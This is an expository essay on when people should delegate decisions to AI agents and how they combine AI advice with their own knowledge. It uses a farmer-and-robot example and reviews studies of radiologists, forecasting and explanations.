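The designer can use a faster method when the correct action is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the person's category and one that depends on the machine's, and the two categories are statistically independent. The designer sorts the person's categories by their contribution to the sum. If these categories are all equally likely, the best set of any given size is an unbroken run in this order, so only a few sets need checking. The problem can also be solved efficiently when either party has only a small, fixed number of features that the other lacks. A designer can also quickly check whether a perfect team is possible.

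In general, however, the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of possible situations, and that number already exceeds a million with 20 features. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for ordinary products.

A designer might instead improve the machine by watching how people use it. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent that people use for holidays but never for business trips. Its designer could drop business trips from the training data, release the improved agent, see where people use it, and repeat. This process always settles on a design eventually, but it may be the wrong one. In one of their examples, the process produces a machine that serves two of the person's four categories, while the best machine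 serves only one of the other two and takes nearly the opposite actions.

In simulations on random problems where the correct action was a weighted sum of the features, this process found the best delegate 39% of the time when the person and the machine each observed one feature, and 52% when each observed six. It did better when the machine observed more features than the person (86% with six against one) and worse when the person observed more (26% with one against six). When it missed the best delegate, the one it found was often nearly as good, especially in problems with many features.

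These simulations may overstate how well the method works, because weighted sums are one of the easy cases. The method would fail completely on the farmer's lidar robot. The designer would start with the robot that leaves everything, find that the farmer never uses it, and so have no cases to improve it with. To discover the useful robot, someone has to ask her which fields she would like to be rid of.

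The theory also assumes that the person knows how well she and the machine do in each of her categories and always lets the better one decide. In experiments that Dessein and Holden (2021) cite, many people gave up expected earnings to keep control.

### Trusting an agent with every decision or only with some

The farmer trusts the picker with one field. Herrmann and colleagues ask what it would take to trust an agent with every decision, and how much less it would take if the principal delegated only some. Their answer depends on the agent's values, accuracy and reach.

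A principal "values" an agent if, for every decision problem, she expects the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. When the principal and agent share values, valuing the agent amounts to total trust. Herrmann and colleagues' own theorem covers agents whose values may differ from the principal's.

Let π be the principal's probabilities and *u* her utility. In each possible state ω of the world, the agent has some expectations E_ω and some utility V_ω. Let [ω] be the set of states in which the agent has the same beliefs and values as it has in ω. The theorem states that the principal values the agent if and only if, for all acts *a* and *b* and every state ω,

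if E_π[u(a) | [ω]] > E_π[u(b) | [ω]], then E_ω[V_ω(a)] > E_ω[V_ω(b)].

So if the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, and then preferred one act to another, the agent would have to share that preference. It also follows that whenever the agent thinks one event more likely than another, the principal must come to think it at least as likely.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that both parties maximise expected utility. It also makes four more technical assumptions:

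- The agent is certain of its own beliefs and values ("clarity").
- For any two acts and any event, there is a third act that does the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't ("richness").
- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, the principal thinks it might choose either ("stochastic choice").
- There are two outcomes, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and for each of them an act that is certain to produce it ("constant acts").

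The proof relies mainly on richness. Suppose that the principal would disagree with the agent about *a* and *b* if she learned its beliefs and values. We can then construct a decision in which the two options differ only if the agent has those beliefs and values. The agent chooses *b*, the principal expects *a* to be better, and no other case makes up for the loss. A single disagreement is therefore enough to produce a decision that she shouldn't delegate, which is why trusting an agent with every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

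The condition can fail because of a perceptual gap even when the robot's values match the farmer's exactly. Suppose the robot that leaves everything has the farmer's payoffs and the correct odds for the farm as a whole. As she stands in the first field, she would rather pick everything than leave everything, but the robot would rather leave everything. She can't trust it with every decision, and no change to its values would help.

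Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show that delegating a narrower range of decisions is less demanding. The bet pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is far too timid, with rain certain whenever it says 60% and impossible whenever it says 40%. If the price is between 0.40 and 0.60, the agent buys exactly when it will rain. At any other price, it does what she would have done by herself. She therefore never does worse by delegating than by deciding alone. Yet at a price of 0.90, if she heard the agent say 60%, she would want to buy and the agent would refuse. This disagreement can't make her worse off than deciding alone, because she is delegating only this bet.

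In practice, a principal needs less than this. She can accept some decisions that she would have made better, as the farmer does with the unripe fruit in the first field, if delegating gives her a higher payoff on average. That average also depends on which problems the agent faces, since they may differ from hers. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open those and two more. Both open a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice's boxes earn her 0.67 on average, while Bob's five would earn her 1.90 because the extra two are good. She should let him choose for her even if he charges a fee of 1.00 per box.

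Greater reach can also make delegation worse. If there is no fence between the farmer's fields, the robot may finish the first and carry on into the second, since it can't tell them apart. She then loses 0.125 per fruit instead of earning 0.475. A fence would limit the robot to the problems she trusts it with, even though it wouldn't improve the robot's values or senses.

Real principals rarely delegate "every decision" in the theorem's sense, which includes decisions constructed purely to expose a disagreement. Delegating to a general-purpose assistant probably comes closest, since its user can't predict what she will ask of it. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often don't maximise any consistent utility, and argue that this makes broad delegation harder still. That is plausible, but the theorem covers only agents that do maximise one. They also suggest that a principal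 could learn when to delegate by trial and error, though this works less well as the stakes rise. A farmer could learn this way if a mistake means only a bad afternoon in the wrong field, but it would be too dangerous for a passenger to find out by experiment how her car treats ambulances.

### When the agent knows more and wants something else

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, list three advantages an agent may have over its principal: greater capabilities, better knowledge, or time that is worth less. The farmer's robot has only the advantage that its time is worth less. Economists have mostly studied agents that know more than their principals and have interests of their own.

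In work before his multitask model with Milgrom, Holmstrom asked which choices a principal should leave open to such an agent. Aghion and Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority. Park (2026) explains in *Behavioural feasible set* that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs whatever her expert recommends has only formal authority.

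Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares handing over a decision with asking the agent for advice. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120. A specialist knows the right figure but always wants 5 more. If the manager lets him decide, her squared error is 25. If she decides without him, her best choice is 100, with an average squared error of 133. Asking him for the figure would still lose some of his knowledge, because he has a reason to exaggerate and she has a reason to discount what he says. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control. If the specialist wanted 12 more than the right figure, her squared error from letting him decide would be 144, so she should decide herself.

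Dessein finds that, in general, the principal should delegate to the better-informed agent unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

Some of this also applies to an agent that shares the principal's goal but knows less than she does. The principal should still weigh the agent's errors against what she would lose by deciding herself, and she may still want to limit its choices. In Holmstrom's problem, the limits restrain an agent that would abuse its freedom, while the farmer's fence protects her from an agent that doesn't know where it is. Korinek and Balwit stress that an agent needs discretion to use its better knowledge. An agent without such knowledge has no use for discretion, and the lidar picker does its job in the first field without exercising any.

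However, uncertainty has opposite effects in the two cases. Dessein's manager should be more willing to delegate when the right budget is harder for her to guess, because the specialist knows it, but the farmer should be less willing to delegate when a field is more mixed, because only she can see which fruit is ripe. Applying the economic rule without checking who has the information would send the robot to the more mixed field, where the farmer should be less willing to use it.

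The argument against relying on advice is also weaker here. An agent that shares the principal's goal has no reason to exaggerate, so communication fails only if it takes too long or the two lack a common vocabulary. If the lidar robot knew the odds for each field, a single word from the farmer would tell it whether to pick. A veto is harmless too, apart from the time it takes her to use it.

Economists have also considered making the agent less informed on purpose. *Informational control and organizational design* examines a principal who can limit how precisely an expert is informed, without learning what he knows. This can reverse Dessein's result, making it better to ask for advice than to delegate even when the two parties' interests are fairly close. In *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso 2009), a principal gives an agent control of one activity so that he will reveal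 more about another. This can help if the activities complement each other but never if they are substitutes. Both methods are for agents who would otherwise withhold information. They don't help the farmer, because her robot already shares everything it knows, and if it makes good use of what it senses, limiting its senses further could only reduce her harvest.

### When the machine decides what to hand over

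So far the person has decided which cases the machine gets. In many systems, the machine instead handles every case by default and passes some to a person. Researchers call training a machine to do this "learning to defer". For example, a content filter might remove obvious spam and send doubtful posts to a moderator.

If the machine chooses well, it hands over a case when it expects its own loss to exceed the person's loss plus the cost of her time, *c*. The pair's expected cost is then

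Σ P(K) × min{ℓ_M(K), ℓ_H(K) + c},

where *K* is one of the machine's categories. The formula resembles the one for the person's handoff, except that the choice now depends on what the machine can tell apart. The lidar robot has a single category, "fruit", so it must hand over either every fruit in both fields or none. Handing over everything is better, and leaves the farmer with the same 0.425 that she earns without a robot.

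A robot with the gripper can be more selective. Suppose the farmer loses 0.20 for each fruit the robot refers to her. Across both fields, her judgement is worth 0.235 for a soft fruit but only 0.17 for a firm one. The robot should therefore refer the soft fruit to her and leave the firm fruit on the tree, which earns 0.435 on average. That is a little better than using no robot, but worse than the 0.475 she gets by sending a lidar picker into the first field. Her choice of what to hand over is worth more than the robot's because only she can tell the fields apart.

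The car trained in a simulator without ambulances has the same problem, with higher stakes. Suppose one street in a thousand has an ambulance and the car can't tell that street from the others. It estimates a 0.1% chance of error on every street. That is correct on average, but the estimate is no higher on the street with the ambulance, so the car doesn't call for help there. A threshold low enough to make it call there would make it call on all thousand streets.

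A machine can sometimes detect that a case is unusual, such as when its lidar picks up a shape absent from its training data. A designer can then have it hand over anything unfamiliar, even if nobody has taught it what the shape means. This helps when the machine lacks experience, but not when it can't perceive what makes a case dangerous, because the case then looks familiar.

Reversing the handoff makes the human the delegate, and Greenwood and colleagues note that their theory then describes how to train her. She should prepare for the cases she will get, which may differ greatly from the usual ones. Suppose the farmer sends a gripper robot into the first field and it calls her only for firm fruit. On the farm as a whole, 17% of firm fruit is ripe, but 70% of the fruit the robot shows her will be ripe. If she has learned that firm fruit is usually green and barely looks at it, she will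 throw away good fruit.

This arrangement is the best so far if it is used properly. The robot picks the soft fruit in the first field, and she judges the firm fruit, which makes up only 13.5% of the total. The first field then earns 0.903 per fruit, and if she handles the second field herself, the average across both is 0.50. She knows which field it is and the robot has already felt the fruit, so each handoff uses information that the other party lacks.

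The same division of labour could work on the road. A driver who knows that a big match is about to end nearby can keep driving, and a car that detects an unusually rough surface can alert her to take over. But if neither the driver nor the car has information about a hidden driveway round the next bend, the driveway gives neither a reason to hand over control.

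## Do people rely on such agents in the right cases, and do explanations help?

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, however accurate it has been. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so that person has decisive information that the formula lacks.

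Meehl's book also helped to establish that statistical formulas often predict better than experts on average, and he did not mean that experts should overrule formulas whenever they feel they know better. An expert who is free to make exceptions can easily make too many. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on judges, many of whom did worse when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. The ideal division of labour between farmer and robot therefore depends on whether people can tell when they know a decisive fact that the robot lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and when they only have a hunch.

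Suppose the farmer walks beside the robot with the gripper and can overrule it on any fruit. In daylight she sees colour perfectly, so she should overrule it whenever they disagree, which raises the harvest from 0.38 to 0.60 per fruit. At dusk she judges colour correctly only 70% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the gripper's. Judging by sight alone, she should leave any fruit that looks green, because only 39% of such fruit is ripe and picking is worthwhile only when the chance of ripeness is above two thirds. But if the robot has found the same fruit soft, that chance is 74%, and she should let the robot pick it. If she overrules the robot at every disagreement, the harvest falls to 0.18.

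### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested how people handle this choice. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Sometimes they also had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers expected people to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had this extra information. They call this naive advice weighting. Participants did tend to do this, and it increased their prediction errors by between 20% and 61%.

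The farmer's case shows that a fixed weight causes errors in both directions. Suppose she always averages her estimate of the probability that a fruit is ripe with the robot's, and picks the fruit if the average is above two thirds.

| How the farmer decides | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Always follows her own eyes | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Averages the two estimates equally | 0.54 | 0.33 |
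| Makes the best use of both | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In daylight, she defers to the robot too much. She can see that a firm fruit is ripe, but the robot's estimate of 16% lowers the average to 58%, so she leaves it. At dusk, she defers too little and leaves ripe, soft fruit because it looks green. No other fixed weight would work in both conditions, because to decide correctly she has to give her own estimate more than 60% of the weight in daylight and less than 43% at dusk. Advice to trust the robot more, or less, would therefore improve her decisions in one half of the day and worsen them in the other.

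### Radiologists with the patient's history

Participants in an online study may not care much about products they will never sell. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, did not use the patient's history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. That history can be decisive. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be pus, fluid, blood or cancer, and whether the patient has a persistent cough helps distinguish pus, which is more likely with a cough, from cancer, which is more likely without one.

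Each radiologist worked with the image alone, with the AI's prediction added, with the patient's history added, and with both. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists assessed each of 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each radiologist's estimate with the average judgement of five chest specialists.

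Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the specialists by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's prediction had no significant effect, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's when they could see its prediction, so they did not ignore it. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result either, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

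On average, gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's prediction improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and worsened it when the AI was unsure. Radiologists who were unsure themselves did better with the prediction, while those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the disease out did worse. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit, but people who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

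This study has one of the strongest designs in the field, since it used real cases and professional participants and compared the same people with and without each kind of information. Its standard for accuracy is less reliable, because the five specialists who set it also saw the patient's history. A radiologist who saw the history might therefore have moved closer to their judgment even where it misled everyone. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using blood tests to establish the diagnosis in a separate analysis of chest X-rays. They also found that radiologists' reports contained useful information that the AI models' predictions lacked, and vice versa.

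### Counting the same evidence twice

The history helped about as much when the radiologists could also see the AI's prediction as when they could not, so they evidently did not forget what only they knew. Their difficulty lay with the X-ray, which they and the AI had both examined. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it).

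The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that she does not. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence from the AI that adds to her own. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. But that mistake alone could not explain the harm, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction.

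The best-fitting version included a further mistake, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they saw themselves. Researchers call this correlation neglect in simple cases, and Agarwal and colleagues call their more general version signal dependence neglect. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance at 60%. The AI has examined the same shadow and puts it at 30%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the AI found the shadow less worrying than she did. But if she treats the 30% as fresh evidence, she compares it with the usual 20% and concludes that it points towards disease. Her odds of 1.5 then rise by a factor of

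(0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8) = 1.71,

which takes her from 60% to 72%. This fits what happened. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates rose on average, whereas an ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The radiologists' knowledge is still useful, because an ideal combination of it with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone.

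*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of this problem. In it, the benefit of AI advice equals the value of what the advice adds to a person's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the advice badly with what the person already knows. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the person would do better without the advice, however accurate it is.

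Suppose the light in the orchard is good enough for the farmer to judge colour correctly 85% of the time, and she also squeezes each fruit herself, feeling exactly what the gripper feels. If a fruit is soft but looks green, the chance that it is ripe is 54%, so she rightly leaves it, and she earns 0.435 per fruit overall. Now the robot reports that the fruit is soft and probably ripe. This adds nothing to what she knows, but if she takes it as new evidence, her estimate jumps to 84%, she picks the fruit, and her earnings fall to 0.38 per fruit. If she gave the report only about a quarter of its proper weight, as the radiologists did, her estimate would rise only to 64% and she would still leave the fruit. Counting the same evidence twice and giving the report too little weight partly cancel out here, so training her to give the robot's reports more weight would make her worse off unless she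 also learned to recognise when they repeat what she already knows.

The theory of Amin and colleagues predicts different results for different amounts of overlap, which they measure as the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Better AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Advice helps | Advice helps | The AI should decide alone |
| Intermediate | Advice does harm | Advice helps | The AI should decide alone |
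| High | Advice does harm | Either the person or the AI should decide alone | The AI should decide alone |

They argue that the last column is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. But an agent with a perceptual gap may stop improving before that point. The robot cannot earn more than 0.38 with the gripper alone, however well it learns to interpret softness, and a farmer who can see colour in daylight earns 0.60 without its advice.

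### How much of the available information people use

Accuracy scores don't distinguish between someone who lacked information and someone who had it but used it badly. Guo and colleagues developed a measure that does, based on the value of information. To a picker that knows nothing else about the fruit, colour is worth 0.60 per fruit and softness 0.38, so the gripper provides 63% of the available value.

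The same calculation works for a person's decisions, because any information she uses should show up in them. The measure is based on what an ideal observer could earn by looking only at those decisions, so a person can score well even when she uses the information badly. Suppose a farmer with perfect eyesight mixes up her instructions, picks every unripe fruit and leaves every ripe one. She loses 0.80 per fruit, but her decisions still contain 100% of the available value, because an observer could do the opposite.

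To see what a signal *V* would add to decisions *D*, Guo and colleagues calculate

R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the most that an ideal decision-maker could earn on average from the information in brackets. If *D* stands for the gripper robot's choices and *V* for colour, this is 0.60 − 0.38, the same 0.22 that a colour sensor is worth to that robot.

In an earlier experiment, 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (videos faked with AI). By this measure, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value. People's judgements contained about 15% when they worked without the AI and about 30% when they could see its prediction. Even an ideal observer of the assisted judgements could therefore recover less than half of the value in the AI's predictions. The measure does not penalise consistent mistakes, such as always being too cautious, so people must have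 changed their minds in ways that were not closely related to whether the AI was right.

The analysis also suggests what people and the AI each missed. People underused flickering faces as a clue more than the AI did. Knowing whether a video showed someone with dark skin would have improved the AI's predictions more than people's judgements, which suggests that people made better use of that clue. But "available value" covers only the AI's predictions, people's judgements and seven features that researchers labelled by hand, so the percentages could change if it included other clues in the videos.

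### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The ideal decision-maker in these calculations knows how reliable the AI is. The farmer can learn this by inspecting a thousand fruits, but a scientist who asks a language model to predict an experiment's result would have to run many experiments. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone who doesn't know the AI's reliability can still be sure of benefiting from its advice.

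In their basic model, a person forecasts some quantity θ, and the AI forecasts it too. She knows how good her own forecasts are and how often the two agree, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. She wants a rule for combining them that never does worse than ignoring the AI, whatever its quality within the range she considers possible, and does better in at least one case. Let φ_H be her forecast, scaled so that it is the best estimate she can make alone. Such a rule exists if and only if

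γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H).

Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the highest she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise.

If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in her forecasts is noise, she can safely use the AI as long as γ is below 0.2. If she is an expert and only a tenth of the variation is noise, γ has to be below 0.04. When her errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and the condition always holds, provided she is sure that the AI is at least slightly informative. When they tend to go in the same direction, a good forecaster can rarely be sure of gaining anything, and the people who can safely use the AI are those with the noisiest forecasts.

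Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of language models, using sets of real-world questions and social science experiments. The errors of people and models were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Byun and Wilder also tried different prompts, including one that told the model to focus on factors others may have missed. Such prompts noticeably reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

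Despite this finding, a person could benefit from any information in a language model's forecasts that her own lack, if she knew exactly how both sets of forecasts relate to the truth. But she would need records of how well the model predicts this kind of question. Agreement between her and the model can't replace those records, because the two tend to be wrong together.

### What an explanation can add

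Explanations might help people see when to overrule an agent by showing them why it recommends something. SHAP, a popular kind of explanation, divides a prediction among the features the system used. For each feature, it calculates how much the prediction changes, on average, when the system takes that feature into account. For a soft fruit, the robot with the gripper could report that it started from 60% ripe and that softness added 27 percentage points. For a firm fruit, it could report that firmness subtracted 44 points.

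Both explanations are correct, but neither mentions colour. An explanation of this kind lists the features the agent used, so it cannot include one that the agent does not represent. The farmer has to notice the omission herself by comparing the list with what she knows about fruit.

People can make that comparison to some extent. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This helped participants judge when to depart from its predictions and reduced their errors by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked, which reduced errors by 34%.

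*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves that when people make random errors in their estimates, asking them how far to adjust a formula's prediction leads to more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecast. Suppose a formula predicts a harvest of 500 crates, and the farmer knows that hail has destroyed one row of trees in twenty. If asked for an adjustment, she can answer "25 crates fewer". To give her own forecast, she would have to estimate the whole harvest again, which would add her random errors about the other nineteen rows.

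Before starting, the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also learned that the AI used only the X-ray, saw 50 examples of its predictions and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. They still gained nothing on average from seeing its predictions during the experiment. Since every participant received the same explanation, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Knowing that the AI lacks the patient's history does not tell a radiologist how much its prediction repeats her own reading of the X-ray. A list of the features an agent uses may help more when the person's knowledge is quite separate from the agent's, as with the farmer who sees colour while the robot feels softness.

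A system can also warn people about individual cases. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested this for outliers, cases with features outside the range of the algorithm's training data. Warnings and endorsements together reduced the distance between participants' predictions and the best possible ones by 49%. Like a rule for handing over unfamiliar cases, such warnings would miss unripe fruit, which looks ordinary to the robot. The farmer needs a warning that the robot cannot see colour. Only a person who knows the robot's sensors could write it, and it would be the same for every fruit.

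### Explanations and over-reliance

Explanations can also make people accept advice that they should reject. Amin and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that adding explanations does not appear to reduce over-reliance on AI and may have increased it in some studies. A list of sensible reasons can reassure people even when it omits a decisive one. Such results have led some researchers to try designs that make people think about a recommendation before they accept it.

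People can also rely on an AI too little. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and the people judging deepfakes failed to use much of the information in its advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice could help in those cases, but it could do harm when a person knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, such as a broken leg, so a useful explanation has to change people's minds in some cases and not in others.

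Guo and colleagues designed an explanation that highlights the features that give an AI information people tend to lack. To test it, they asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the AI could interpret them but people could not. Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw a SHAP explanation, and some saw a SHAP explanation with the highlighting.

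With an AI that used all six features, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. The ordinary explanation did no better, at 5.88 points, but the highlighted one reduced error by 6.94. A second AI was about equally accurate but used only the four features that people understood. With that AI, the highlighted explanation reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than that AI's average of 5.96 across all three conditions. Highlighting therefore seems to help only when the AI uses features beyond those people already understand.

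In this experiment the person, not the AI, had the perceptual gap. The highlights showed people when to rely more on the AI, whereas the farmer in daylight needs to know when to rely on it less. The researchers also built the gap into the task as a proof of concept, so the result does not show how well highlighting would work when nobody knows in advance which party cannot perceive what.

Guo and Spiess propose showing people a few features of each case instead of a prediction. Their algorithm examines all the features and selects which ones to show for each case. The person then draws her own conclusion, which can take account of things only she knows. This might also reduce double counting. A farmer who has just squeezed a fruit will recognise "soft" as something she already knew, but she might treat "87% likely to be ripe" as new evidence even if it is partly based on the fruit's softness.

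The choice of which features to report also conveys information. If a robot reports only unusual readings and does not mention size, a sophisticated farmer infers that the size is normal, while a naive one ignores the omission and relies on her general knowledge of fruit. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection of features designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and that finding the best selection for sophisticated readers is NP-hard. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers, which is easier to compute and gave good results for both kinds of reader in the settings they analysed.

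In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. These selections even worked better than showing all 43 characteristics other than price, because the algorithm can omit a true fact that would push the reader's estimate in the wrong direction. But the readers were mathematical models, not people. To identify what will mislead the reader, an algorithm must have a good estimate of the right answer, and the lidar robot has none. It could choose which measurements of a fruit to show the farmer, but they would not include colour.

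### After a visible mistake

People often discount advice from an algorithm more than advice from a person, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A perceptual gap is likely to make it worse, because the agent's mistakes look foolish to anyone who perceives the feature the agent can't. For example, the farmer can see at a glance that the robot has picked a green fruit, but she may never notice when it correctly picks a soft fruit that she would have misjudged at dusk.

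In the field where 95% of the fruit is ripe, the robot that picks everything has a 64% chance of picking at least one unripe fruit among its first twenty. If the farmer then sends the robot back to the shed and harvests the field herself, her payoff falls from 0.85 to 0.75 per fruit. She already expected one unripe fruit in twenty when she decided to use the robot, so seeing one is no reason to change her mind.
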